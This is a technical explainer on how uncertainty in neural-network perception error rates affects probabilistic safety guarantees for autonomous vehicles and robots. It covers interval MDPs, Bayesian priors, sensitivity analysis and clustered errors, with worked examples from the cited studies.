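Păsăreanu and colleagues computed intervals for TaxiNet's two failure probabilities with FACT, a tool that Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues introduced. FACT first computes intervals for the transition probabilities from the counts in the confusion matrices. It then derives a formula for the safety property with those probabilities as variables (the robot's collision formula above is a simple example). Finally, it finds the range of values the formula can take within the intervals. Each probability is a single variable in the formula, so it keeps the same value wherever the model uses it.

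Păsăreanu and colleagues used confidence levels from 95% to 99% and a time limit of N = 4 in the model. Their charts of the confidence intervals have scales that end at 4% for leaving the taxiway and 6% for turning too far. The intervals were narrower with the run-time guard, even though fewer images pass the guard. One likely reason is that the guard makes the harmful errors rarer, and the count of a rare error varies less from one sample to the next.

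FACT could not go beyond N = 4 within two hours, whereas PRISM needed less than 0.1 seconds at N = 30 to compute a single probability from point estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention a faster successor to FACT but found it not yet mature enough for their models.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also left out all transitions that did not occur in the data. The stated confidence levels therefore hold only if the unseen errors, including mistaking a left heading for a right one, are impossible. The researchers suggest that formal proofs could establish this but provide none. Without such a proof, one could keep these transitions and give each a range from 0 to its upper limit.

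### When the error rate changes with distance

As TaxiNet's two left positions showed, an average error rate can be wrong for some of the states it covers, and so can an interval around that average. The same problem arises when a car's camera detects an obstacle more reliably at 30 m than at 40 m. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, address both this problem and the limited number of samples. They build an interval MDP in three steps:

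1. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. They compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of detection in each bin. To keep the total error at α with |S| bins, each interval has an allowed error of α/|S|.
3. They fit a logistic curve to all the data, giving the estimated detection probability at each distance. The difference between the curve's highest and lowest values in a bin is the enlargement. They subtract it from the interval's lower limit and add it to the upper limit.

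The enlargement works because each detection probability in a bin differs from the bin's average by at most the range within that bin. If the original interval contains the average and the enlargement is at least as large as the true range, the enlarged interval contains the detection probability at every distance in the bin. The union bound extends this to all bins together.

From this, Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the system's true probability of being safe lies within the computed range. The proof also requires a model of the car and its controller that includes everything they can do. Such models typically allow several next states for each bin, so the computed safety probability would be a range even without statistical uncertainty.

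The theorem assumes that the enlargement is at least as large as the true variation within each bin. Cleaveland and colleagues say this largely held in their case studies, but they leave investigating it theoretically to future work. The logistic curve is smooth, so it could miss a sudden drop in detection at one distance, such as one caused by a reflection. The enlargement is also estimated from the same limited data, but none of the theorem's allowed error α covers mistakes in that estimate.

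#### How wide should the bins be?

Narrow bins have few inputs each, which widens the statistical interval. Wide bins have more inputs but also more variation, which requires a larger enlargement. For one of their experiments, Cleaveland and colleagues used an artificial detector whose detection probability at distance x metres is

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.1(x − 35))).

This is 95% at 5 m, 50% at 35 m and 18% at 50 m. Suppose there are 20 test inputs per metre and the detector finds the obstacle in half of those in the bin centred on 35 m. Using separate 95% intervals, without the correction for the number of bins, the total width of the range is:

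| Bin width | Inputs in bin | Width of statistical interval | Added by enlargement | Total width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 20 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 2 m | 40 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 4 m | 80 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 10 m | 200 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

Here the best width is between 2 and 4 m, but it would be smaller with more data. Narrower bins also create a larger model, which takes longer to check.

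#### The braking experiments

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on an automatic emergency brake. A car approaches a stationary obstacle and must stop before it gets within 5 m. When the network detects the obstacle, the controller chooses no braking, light braking or full braking, based on the time to collision and how much room a human driver would have to react. The controller doesn't brake without a detection.

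They compared their full method with three others. The first, which Badithela and colleagues proposed, uses the point estimate for each bin. The second uses the Clopper-Pearson intervals without enlargement, and the third uses the statistical intervals of the fitted logistic curve. For the artificial detector, they also included a fifth model that uses the true probabilities.

With the artificial detector, a starting distance of 50 m and a speed of 20 m/s, the full method's range contained the true safety probability at every bin width. The intervals without enlargement contained it only when the bins were very small. The logistic intervals were almost as good as knowing the true probabilities, but only because the detector followed a logistic curve. This also made the experiment favourable to the full method's main assumption. The full method's ranges were wide for large bins, and they still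 contained the true probability with 70% of the enlargement.

The more demanding test used a version of the YOLO11 object detector in the driving simulator CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. To measure detection, the researchers drove towards the obstacle 500 times at a constant 6 m/s from about 210 m away, producing 181,000 data points. They then ran the braking system 500 times from 50 m at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 of these runs, giving a 95% interval of 62% to 70% for the crash probability. The braking system performed very poorly, but the measured crash rate gives a clear value against which to test the predictions.

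| Method | Did its range contain the measured result? |
|---|---|
| Point estimates | Never |
| Intervals without enlargement | Only with small bins |
| Intervals of the logistic curve | Not with small bins |
| Full method | At every bin width tested |

The sampling error was small in this experiment. With 5 m bins, each bin would contain about 4,300 data points, so for a total error of 5%, the statistical intervals would extend no more than about 2.5 percentage points either way. In wide bins, most of the uncertainty therefore came from changes in the detection rate with distance, which more data would not reduce unless the bins also became narrower. The calculation treats the data points as independent, although about 360 came from each drive.

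The results support the method, but they do not directly test the assumption behind the theorem. The overall range can contain the true safety probability even if the interval for one bin is wrong, because an interval that is too wide elsewhere may compensate. Testing the assumption would require measuring detection at closely spaced distances within each bin.

### Using prior knowledge

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible error rates that represents what is known before testing. Combining the prior with the test results gives a posterior distribution. A 95% credible interval contains the error rate with 95% probability, given the prior and the data. Many people mistakenly interpret confidence intervals this way.

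With plenty of data and a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, the two approaches give similar results. For TaxiNet's zero cell, this prior gives a 95% upper limit of 0.0014, the same as before. If the developers trust an earlier version of the network and choose a prior equivalent to another 10,000 images without this error, the limit falls to 0.00025 without any further testing of the new network. If retraining introduced the error, this limit could be far too low.

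Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid credible intervals because they see no way to justify a particular prior for Markov models in general. In *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023) instead use incomplete or disputed prior knowledge, and consider their framework superior to FACT's intervals for that reason. They estimate rates of events over time, not errors per image, and treat regular and very rare events differently.

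For regular events, experts state a range for the rate, λ₀, and a range for how much observation time, t₀, their opinion is worth. After n events in time t, each combination gives the estimate

λ = (t₀λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t).

The method reports the lowest and highest values of the failure rate λ. Suppose experts expect 0.01 to 0.03 failures per minute, and their opinion is given the same weight as 100 to 200 minutes of observation. If a robot then fails 4 times in 200 minutes, the estimated range is 0.015 to 0.025. If the experts are wrong and the robot fails 12 times in 200 minutes, or 0.06 times per minute, the range is 0.035 to 0.05, which is below the observed rate. Even after 2,000 minutes with 120 failures, the upper end of the range is 0.0586, still below the observed 0.06.

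This range shows how much the expected rate depends on the choice of prior. It isn't a credible interval, because it leaves out the uncertainty that remains under each prior. If the experts all agreed on one rate and one weight, the range would be a single number even after only a minute of observation. An interval MDP built from these ranges therefore has no stated probability of containing the true system, whereas Cleaveland and colleagues' model has one under its assumptions.

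For events that have never occurred, such as a catastrophic failure, the method needs only a few statements about the rate, for example an 88% probability that it is below 10⁻⁸ and a 10% probability that it is between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. Zhao and colleagues used roughly these values for the rate at which an underwater robot damages itself or the mooring chains it cleans. Many priors fit such statements, and the method finds the lowest and highest expected rates these priors can give after a period without a failure.

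These expert statements can influence the result far more than the data. After 10,000 time units without damage, the highest expected rate is about 8 × 10⁻⁷ per unit, while the usual 95% upper limit for an event that did not occur in that time is 3 × 10⁻⁴. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is an expected value and the second is a limit. But even a prior that treats all rates as equally likely would give an expected rate of 10⁻⁴, so the experts' statements account for most of the difference. However, no amount of failure-free operation can bring the highest expected rate below 10⁻⁸, because the statements allow the entire 88% to be at exactly that rate.

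In a simulated mission, the robot inspected six chains and recomputed its risk and energy use before each cleaning attempt. It could attempt a cleaning only if the probability of catastrophic damage on the mission was at most 5% and it had enough energy. At the third chain, it failed twice before succeeding, and each failure left it with fewer permitted plans. The mission shows that a robot can update its estimates while it works, but not that the ranges contain the true rates. In separate experiments, Zhao and colleagues found that the ranges narrowed around the true rate when the prior included it. When the prior was wrong, giving it a lot of weight meant the estimates needed many more observations to approach the true rate.

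## How far does a safety guarantee move when the probabilities are wrong?

The effect of an error in the miss rate depends on the model as well as the data. An error of a few percentage points may hardly change one system's safety result but determine whether another system meets its requirement. Fan and Lin's robot model is small enough that a single formula can express the whole relationship between the miss rate and the safety result.

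### The robot's safety as a formula

In the model that Fan and Lin use, the robot proceeds on "clear", and waits and looks again on "on collision course". With the same surroundings as before, miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, one look has five possible outcomes:

| Situation and output | Probability | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| No other agent | 0.2 | Sets off |
| Collision course, missed | 0.2m | Sets off and collides |
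| Collision course, detected | 0.2(1 − m) | Waits |
| Clear, false alarm | 0.6f | Waits |
| Clear, recognised | 0.6(1 − f) | Sets off |

Let V be the probability that the model eventually records a collision. After a detected collision course, the model keeps the true class "on collision course" until it next observes another agent. If the other agent has left by the next look, which happens with probability 0.2, the robot sets off with the old class and the model records a collision. The probability of a recorded collision after such a wait is therefore 0.2 + V, and

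V = 0.2m + 0.2(1 − m)(0.2 + V) + 0.6fV.

Solving for V gives

P(safe) = 1 − V = 1 − 0.2(0.2 + 0.8m) / (0.8 + 0.2m − 0.6f).

This formula follows from Fan and Lin's description and the assumption about the old class, though they do not write it out. With m = 0.0476 and f = 0.1266, it gives their published 93.51%.

Fan and Lin build on the DeepDECS code by Calinescu and colleagues, which has the same feature. Only the observation step updates the true class, and the robot skips that step when it sees no other agent. One remedy is to give "setting off with another agent nearby" its own state and count collisions only there. The chain then has the simpler collision formula from the previous section, 0.2m / (0.8 + 0.2m − 0.6f).

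| One waypoint | Published chain | Corrected chain |
|---|---|---|
| Safety with the measured rates | 93.5% | 98.7% |
| Safety with a perfect classifier | 95% | 100% |
| Change per extra point of miss rate | −0.20 points | −0.27 points |
| Change per extra point of false-alarm rate | −0.05 points | −0.01 points |
| Miss rate at which safety falls below 90% | 23% | 40% |

At a single waypoint, the uncertainty from the small test set has little effect on the published chain's safety. The classifier missed ten of 210 collision courses, which gives a 95% interval of about 2.3% to 8.6% for its miss rate. Across that interval, safety falls only from 94.0% to 92.7%. The labelling choice changes it four times as much. On a journey with three such waypoints, this controller could not reach 90% safety in the published chain even with a perfect classifier, because 0.95³ is 85.7%.

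### False alarms and high recall

In both chains, after each false alarm, the network may miss a hazard on its next look. In the published chain, it may also correctly detect a real hazard on that look, and the model may still record a collision when the other agent leaves.

The correction changes which classifier looks better. Suppose a developer lowers the alarm threshold, which cuts the miss rate from 4.8% to 2% but raises the false-alarm rate from 12.7% to 50%. Safety then falls from 93.5% to 91.4% in the published chain but rises from 98.7% to 99.2% in the corrected one. A robot that waits whenever another agent is near would never actually collide, yet the published chain gives it a safety of only 80%.

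The requirement itself can also create such a trade-off. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* (Badithela, 2024) studies a car that must stop just before a crosswalk if a pedestrian is there and must not stop otherwise. Developers of such systems often maximise recall so that the network misses few pedestrians, but this usually lowers precision, because more of the "pedestrian" outputs are false.

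Badithela builds a confusion matrix from each pair of recall and precision values and checks the resulting Markov chain. Her formulas give a 5% probability of mistaking an obstacle for a pedestrian when recall and precision are both 0.9, and 33% when recall is 0.99 and precision is 0.6. In the second case, the car stops more reliably for pedestrians but also more often for obstacles, which violates the second half of the requirement. Maximising recall therefore does not necessarily make the system safer overall. This conclusion depends on treating an unnecessary stop as a safety violation. If the requirement covered only pedestrians, high recall would still be better.

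### Counting the errors that affect the task

An ordinary confusion matrix can also count errors that don't affect what the car should do. If three pedestrians stand together and the network detects two, the matrix includes one miss, although the car has enough information to stop. Badithela therefore replaces object classes with statements that the controller uses, such as "there is a pedestrian". The classes of the new table are the possible combinations of true statements: nothing, pedestrians only, obstacles only, or both. She also builds a separate table for each 10 m interval of distance.

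This can be too lenient. If the network detects a pedestrian behind the car and misses one in front, "there is a pedestrian" still counts as correct. Badithela's third version divides each distance band into patches about as wide as a car (2.5 m) and evaluates the statements separately in each patch.

She applied all three versions to a pretrained network that detects objects in laser scans of city streets. For distances up to 10 m, her counts give these rates:

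| What the table counts | Correct |
|---|---|
| Individual pedestrians | 64% |
| Scenes with pedestrians but no obstacles | 72% |
| Patches with pedestrians but no obstacles | 65% |

When a pedestrian is at the crosswalk, the patch-based table gives a computed probability of the car meeting its requirement that lies between the results from the other two versions. All the results are far below the 0.999999 or more that Badithela says such applications often require. She attributes this to the network using only one type of sensor and the model not tracking objects from one frame to the next. In a separate test with randomly generated tables, the probability came close to 1 once the detection rate for pedestrians exceeded 99%.

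#### Working back from the requirement

One can also start from the required safety and calculate the error rates that would be acceptable. For the robot's published chain, requiring P(safe) ≥ 0.9 and rearranging the formula gives

0.14m + 0.06f ≤ 0.04.

A network that never raised a false alarm could miss up to 28.6% of collision courses, and one that never missed a collision course could raise false alarms on up to 66.7% of clear inputs.

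Badithela does this for the crosswalk with lower bounds fitted to sampled results. If TP is the detection rate for a class, the probability of meeting the requirement is at least

- 1.58 × TP − 0.622 when a pedestrian is present, for TP of at least 0.6
- 0.068 × TP + 0.93 when another obstacle is present, for TP of at least 0.3.

The first bound rises by 1.58 points for every extra point of detection rate, and the second by only 0.07, so improving pedestrian recognition raises the guarantee much more. To guarantee a probability of 0.89 at a distance of one unit, the network must detect about 96% of pedestrians. The example's requirement weakens with distance and guarantees nothing at ten units, so it illustrates the method but would not be an adequate standard for a real car. The bounds are also fitted to samples, so they may not hold for every possible confusion matrix.

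### Slopes in larger models

A Markov chain whose transition probabilities are formulas in unknown quantities, such as m and f, is called a parametric Markov chain. If these formulas are polynomials or ratios of polynomials, the probability of eventually reaching a given set of states is also a ratio of polynomials, like the robot's. The slope with respect to one error rate then has a simple meaning:

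slope = (expected number of times the error could occur) × (difference in outcome between making it and not making it)

In the corrected robot chain, the robot faces a collision course 0.273 times per waypoint on average. A miss leads to a collision with probability 1, while a detection leads to another look, after which the probability of a collision is 0.013. The slope is therefore 0.273 × (1 − 0.013) = 0.27, as in the table.

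The first factor can become large if a system keeps returning to the same decision. Suppose another agent is always nearby and the false-alarm rate is 90%. The robot then faces 2.9 collision courses per waypoint on average. The slope rises from 0.27 to about 2.5, so the same one-point error in the miss rate has about nine times the effect.

For a chain with many states, a computer finds the slopes by solving linear equations. Gall, Hasuo and Seiller (2026), in *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains*, describe the standard method. If A holds the transition probabilities between non-final states and b the probabilities of moving directly to a collision, the vector x of collision probabilities satisfies x = Ax + b. Differentiating both sides gives

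∂x = (I − A)⁻¹((∂A)x + ∂b),

where I is the identity matrix. One first solves for x, then solves a second system with the same matrix for each unknown rate.

This is usually more practical than deriving the full formula. Gall and colleagues note that the best tools for symbolically exploring all parameter values rarely handle more than dozens of parameters. TaxiNet's separate tables for position and heading already contain 26 free probabilities, and a joint table would have 210.

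Gall and colleagues also propose a method that needs only simulated runs and never stores the whole matrix. For each run, it adds up the derivatives of the log-probabilities along the path and multiplies the sum by the run's outcome. It then averages these products over all runs. In the corrected robot chain, the outcome is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. A run that ends in a collision contributes 1/m = 21 for the miss, minus 1/(1 − m) = 1.05 for each collision course detected earlier. The average is again 0.27.

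Gall and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average if every run eventually ends and the probabilities meet some regularity conditions. The estimate still varies randomly from one set of runs to another, and only about one robot run in 77 ends in a collision, so most runs contribute nothing to it. One of the conditions excludes errors with an estimated probability of exactly zero, because the simulation would never produce them. The method therefore cannot estimate how much TaxiNet's safety would change if the network could mistake a left heading for a right one.

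### Where more test data help most

A rate with a steep slope may already be well known, so the slope alone does not show where to collect more data. Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, illustrate this with a vehicle that delivers a package across five types of terrain. The vehicle has an unknown probability of slipping and failing to move on each type of terrain. The estimated probabilities give an average trip of 25.51 steps, but the true average is 21.62.

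| Terrain | True slip rate | Estimate | Samples | Extra steps per unit of slip rate | Change in upper bound from one more sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 12 | 16.00 | −2.74 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 36 | 2.93 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 60 | 22.96 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 22 | 8.59 | −0.16 |

Travel time is most sensitive to terrain 4, but that terrain also has the most samples. Terrain 3 has no effect because the vehicle never crosses it. To account for sample sizes, Badings and colleagues replace each estimate with an interval that narrows as samples accumulate, and calculate how much one more sample would lower the upper bound on travel time. By this measure, terrain 1 is clearly the best one to sample next.

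The true rates confirm this. The figures match a route with four moves on terrain 1, each taking 1/(1 − slip rate) attempts on average. Correcting the slip rate there from 0.50 to 0.25 shortens the trip by 4 × (2 − 1.33) = 2.67 steps, more than two-thirds of the total error. Multiplying the slope by the change in rate gives 16 × 0.25 = 4 steps, which is too high because the slope is accurate only for very small changes.

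For the robot's published chain, the same reasoning favours labelling more collision courses, because each one reduces the statistical variance of the safety estimate about 700 times as much as one more labelled clear input. Badings and colleagues computed such slopes for models with over a million states and thousands of parameters. They also showed how to find the few parameters with the largest effects without computing every slope.

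### How errors add up over a long run

There is a simple general bound for a run of n steps. Suppose that in every state, the estimated and true transition probabilities differ by at most ε, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. One can imagine running both chains side by side so that they make the same move with probability at least 1 − ε at every step. They then stay together for all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The probabilities of any event within those steps can therefore differ by at most

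1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ nε.

This bound can be computed without knowing the system's structure, but it is often far too cautious. If the robot's miss rate is really 8.6% instead of 4.8%, ε is 0.038, and nε exceeds 1 after 27 looks. The bound assumes that the robot is on a collision course at every look, although this is true of only one look in five.

The collision formula gives a more useful answer. The table assumes that the waypoints are independent and uses the corrected chain:

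| Waypoints | Safe if the miss rate is 4.8% | Safe if it is 8.6% | Difference in points | Waypoints × difference at one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 97.7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 93.7% | 88.9% | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 77.0% | 62.5% | 14.5 | 20.4 |
| 50 | 52.0% | 30.9% | 21.1 | 51.1 |

The error grows almost in proportion to the journey's length at first, then more slowly. It eventually shrinks because the robot almost certainly collides on a very long journey with either miss rate.

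Strict requirements are more sensitive in another way. In the corrected chain, the collision probability is almost proportional to the miss rate, so a miss rate twice the estimate nearly doubles the risk. That doubling hardly matters if the requirement allows collisions on 10% of journeys and the model predicts 1%. But if the requirement allows one collision in a million journeys and the model predicts 0.9 in a million, a miss rate one-eighth higher than the estimate is enough to break the guarantee.

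### Choosing a controller from estimated rates

The errors discussed so far could make the result too high or too low, but choosing the option that looks best biases it towards optimism. Suppose developers train ten networks, each with a true miss rate of 5% on collision courses, and test each on 210 separate examples. On average, a network misses 10.5 examples, while the best of the ten misses about 5.9. The best network's measured miss rate would then be about 2.8%, although it is no better than the others.

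The same happens when a tool searches for the best controller. Suppose the safety estimate for each fixed controller is right on average. The tool picks the controller with the highest estimate, which is at least as high as the estimate for the safest controller. On average, the highest estimate is therefore at least as high as the best achievable safety, and so at least as high as the chosen controller's real safety. The gap between the chosen controller's estimated and real safety tends to be larger when the controllers are similar and there is little data.

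The number of controllers is a poor measure of this effect. Calinescu and colleagues compared 14,641 controllers for the robot with one check, but computed all their results from the same few error probabilities. Splitting the data into more groups is riskier. In the earlier example of three checks and eight groups, if the checks were useless, at least one group would contain none of the ten misses 97% of the time. A controller that proceeded only after a "clear" output in such a group would have a computed collision probability of zero in the corrected chain, although the real probability would be about 0.45% per waypoint.

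#### Robust synthesis

One remedy is for the tool to rate each controller by its lowest safety over the intervals for the error probabilities, instead of by its estimated safety, and choose the one with the highest rating. If the intervals contain all the true probabilities, every controller is at least as safe as its rating, no matter how many the tool searches. This includes the controller it chooses.

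For the coin-toss check that three of the ten misses passed, the computed collision probability was 0.61% and the real one was 1.02%. With 95% confidence for both groups together, up to 4.1% of collision courses could be misses that pass the check. The worst-case collision probability is then about 1.8%, if the rates for clear inputs are exact. This bound is above the real probability but nearly three times the computed one. Robust synthesis may therefore choose a slower controller than necessary or find none that meets the requirement. Searching for the worst case also takes more computation.

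#### Fresh test data

The other remedy is to choose the controller with one set of data and evaluate it with another. The second set played no part in the choice, so its results are not biased towards the chosen controller. However, splitting the data leaves fewer examples for each task. If the robot's developers kept half of their 210 collision courses for the final test and found five misses among those 105, the interval for the miss rate would run from 1.6% to 10.8%, compared with 2.3% to 8.6% for the full set.

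Developers can also test the complete system. For the earlier version of their paper, Calinescu and colleagues ran the selected robot controllers in their simulator on journeys of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 waypoints, with 100 journeys of each length. The differences between the predicted and observed collision probabilities shrank rapidly as the journeys got longer. This supports the predictions for inputs from that simulator, but not for a real warehouse. A simulation that counts physical contact can also expose a mistake in the model's structure, such as the outdated collision label, that more precise error rates would not fix.

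Test data are no longer fresh once someone uses the results to make another choice. If a controller fails and the developers pick a new one in response, they need new data or a stricter test. For example, they could plan for up to ten attempts on the same data and allow each an error probability of 0.5% instead of 5%. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% would then take 528 collision courses without a miss, instead of 299.

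## What if errors cluster in time or depend on the situation?

Fresh test images can confirm that a network misses 5% of hazards, but not whether it misses them one frame at a time or in long runs. In a Markov chain, the probability of a sequence of steps is the product of the steps' probabilities. If those come from a confusion matrix, the product is correct only if, given the modelled state, each classification errs independently of the earlier ones. The table compares this with a network that also misses 5% of hazards overall but follows one miss with another 80% of the time:

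| Misses in a row | Independent errors | Clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.0000000000001 | 0.007 |

Both networks have the same confusion matrix. The one with clustered errors starts a new run of misses less often, after about 1% of detections.

The effect of clustering depends on how many misses it takes to cause an accident. The warehouse robot can collide after one miss, so clustering has little effect on its risk. But if its developers make it wait for two "clear" outputs in a row before proceeding, the probability of overlooking a collision course falls from 4.76% to 0.23% with independent errors, and only to 3.8% with clustered errors.

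### Why errors cluster

Consecutive frames usually share light, weather, obstructions and objects, which most models leave out of the state. *The missing link* (2021), which presents a template for arguing that a car's perception is safe, gives the example of a car turning left across traffic. If the turning car misjudges an oncoming car's position in several frames, it may also misjudge that car's speed. The template treats such errors as independent if rain or snow causes them, but not if the cause is the reflectance of the oncoming car's surface, which affects every frame.

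A hidden condition can make errors cluster even if they are independent within each condition. Suppose 5% of obstacles are dark, and the network misses 81% of those and 1% of all others. The overall miss rate is again 5%. After one miss, there is an 81% chance that the obstacle is dark, so the chance of a second miss is 66%. The probability of five misses in a row is 0.05 × 0.81⁵, or 1.7%.

*Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) distinguishes random jumps, measurement noise and bounded bias. Averaging several frames reduces independent noise but does not reduce a constant bias.

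Some misses are brief, however. *Failing to Learn* (2017) notes that detectors often lose an object from one frame to the next even when little has moved, and that tracking software can often follow it across the gap. But a tracker needs at least one earlier detection, so it cannot help with an object the network has never detected.

Errors can still be correlated after they are binned by distance. In the street-scene counts from *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, the network fails to recognise between 34% and 40% of pedestrians in each of the four 10 m bands up to 40 m, so distance explains very little about which pedestrians it misses. For a car that looks once in each band, multiplying the four rates, which assumes that the misses are independent, gives a 1.8% probability of missing a pedestrian every time. If the network missed largely the same pedestrians in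 every band, that probability could be as high as 34%.

The system's own behaviour can also change the miss rate in a given state. *Persistent self-supervised learning principle* (2016) describes a drone that learned to judge distances with one camera, using a stereo camera as the reference. On recorded data, with its threshold set to detect 96% of obstacles, it raised false alarms on 47% of the other inputs. In ten test flights, it detected an average of 47% of obstacles, with 11% false alarms. The paper attributes much of the lower detection rate to the drone's behaviour. When the drone recognised a wall early, it turned away before the stereo camera registered an obstacle, so most of the obstacles counted were ones it had recognised late or not at all.

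Braking can change the miss rate of a car's obstacle detector. Suppose a network never detects 5% of obstacles and always detects the rest. Test drives at constant speed would show a 5% miss rate at every distance. In operation, the car would stop early for every detectable obstacle, so it would only get close to the undetectable ones, and its miss rate at close range would be 100%.

### Measurements and simulations from driving

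In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues measured the effect of clustering on traffic-sign recognition. They used 1,307 series of about 30 images, each taken as a car approached a single sign, and added effects such as rain, darkness and dirt on the lens. They tested on 392 of the series, applying 28 different combinations of these effects to each and using ten consecutive images per combination.

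The network misclassified 7.89% of the images. A majority vote over all ten outputs in a series reduced this to 3.69%. The vote can only be wrong if at least five of the ten outputs are wrong, which would happen less than 0.06% of the time if the errors were independent. The measured rate is more than 60 times as high. Some of this clustering comes from the researchers' design, because most of the added effects stayed the same throughout a series. However, they chose realistic combinations of effects based on weather records and street locations.

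They also tested ways to estimate the probability that the vote is wrong. "Overconfidence" here is the part of the Brier score caused by estimates that are too low:

| Estimate for the vote | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the single-image estimates | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Highest single-image estimate | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Time-series wrapper | 0.0356 | 0.0 |

Multiplying the estimates, which assumes that errors are independent, gives a better Brier score than taking the highest one, but is far more overconfident. The wrapper instead groups cases by features of the whole series, such as the share of outputs that agree with the vote, and counts the errors in each group. For 66% of the cases, it gave an upper limit of 0.72% on the error probability, with 99.9% confidence. The calibration data contained only 392 original series, each reused 28 times, so the stated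 confidence is too high if the calculation treated every image as an independent trial.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) studied how clustering affects safety by running the open-source driving software Apollo in a simulator and making it lose sight of the vehicle ahead at random. A two-state Markov chain controlled the share of time that the vehicle was visible and the average length of the gaps. Raising the share beyond about 75% did not reduce collisions further. The length of the gaps mattered much more, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low share if the gaps were short.

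Frequent short errors were more dangerous in another scenario, where a pedestrian crossed the road. The software detected the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes treated them as a new object. As the probability of this error approached 50%, the software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. Piazzoni and colleagues chose these error patterns by hand, so the simulations show what clustered errors can cause but not how common they are.

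### Repeated readings and paired outputs

The model of TaxiNet's guard does not account for glare that spoils several pictures in a row, so its probability of ten consecutive failed checks is only about 3 in 100 million. If 17.9% of pictures still fail overall but a failure is followed by another 80% of the time, the probability is 0.179 × 0.8⁹, or 2.4%. The system would then abort far more often than the model predicts.

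Aborting may be safe, but the chain may be wrong about images that pass after a failed check. It assigns them the same error rates as images that pass at the first attempt, but if the glare has only weakened slightly, the network's estimate may be worse than usual. Testing this would require counting errors separately for images that follow a failed check.

Errors can also cluster within a single image. TaxiNet gets the heading wrong 30% of the time and the position wrong 38% of the time. Păsăreanu and colleagues treat these errors as independent for simplicity, which implies that both are wrong in about 11% of images. Given only the two error rates, the true share could be anywhere from 0% to 30%.

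Even two separate detectors can make errors on the same images. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4* (2023), which concerns driverless freight trains, proposes running both detectors on the same image sequences and comparing their errors. It excludes fog and snowstorms, which the sensors can recognise themselves, and tests whether the detectors otherwise judge images in similar ways. Two detectors that each miss 5% of obstacles would both miss the same obstacle 0.25% of the time if their errors were independent, but up to 5% of the time if they were not.

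### Do intervals cover the dependence?

Suppose a test finds 50 misses in 1,000 hazards, which gives a 95% interval of 3.7% to 6.5% for the miss rate. An interval MDP lets the miss probability take any value in this range at each step, including values that depend on earlier errors. Its guarantee therefore covers weak dependence, as long as the probability of a miss, given everything that has happened so far, stays within the range.

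In the clustered example, the probability of a miss is 80% after a miss and about 1% after a detection, both outside the interval. The interval model's worst case for five misses in a row is 0.065⁵, or about one in a million, while the true probability is one in 50. Extending the interval to 80% would make the guarantee valid again, but the model could then use 80% at every step. The worst case would be 0.8⁵, or 33%, about 16 times the true value.

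Cleaveland and colleagues' enlarged intervals have the same limitation. They allow the detection rate to change with distance, but the proof assigns each true state one detection probability, regardless of what happened in earlier frames.

Clustering also makes the interval too narrow. If a miss has an 80% chance of being followed by another in the next frame, 1,000 consecutive frames determine the miss rate only about as precisely as 120 independent ones.

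### Modelling the dependence

The costs below are relative to a model with one error table and no memory:

| Remedy | Data needed | Model size | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate error rates for c conditions | A test set for each condition, and how often each occurs | Up to c times as many states | Misses conditions that nobody listed |
| Memory of the last error | Labelled consecutive frames | About twice as many states | Can underestimate long runs |
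| Error model with h hidden states | Many long labelled sequences | Up to h times as many states | Hidden states may not match the real causes |
| Worst-case choice among c conditions | A test set for each condition | Up to c times as many states | Can be very pessimistic |
| Tests of whole runs | Many independent runs | No change | Result applies to one controller |

A model can use a separate error rate for each condition. *The missing link* suggests estimating how common each condition is from sources such as weather records and vehicle sales. The model must also keep the condition fixed for as long as it would last in reality. If the model with dark obstacles chose "dark" or "not dark" again at every look, each look would have an independent 5% chance of a miss, and the misses would no longer cluster.

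The model's state can record whether the previous output was a miss, so that the probability of the next miss depends on it. However, the probability of a repeated miss has to be estimated from few frames. With a 5% miss rate, only about 50 of 1,000 hazard frames follow a miss. If 40 of those are also misses, the 95% interval for the repeat probability is 66% to 90%. The probability of five misses in a row could then be from 1.0% to 3.3%, even if the overall miss rate were known exactly.

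Conditioning on only the previous result may also not be enough. In the example with dark obstacles, the probability of another miss is 66% after one miss but approaches 81% as the misses continue. A model that always uses 66% gives a 0.9% probability of five misses in a row, about half the true value, and underestimates the probability of ten in a row by a factor of five.

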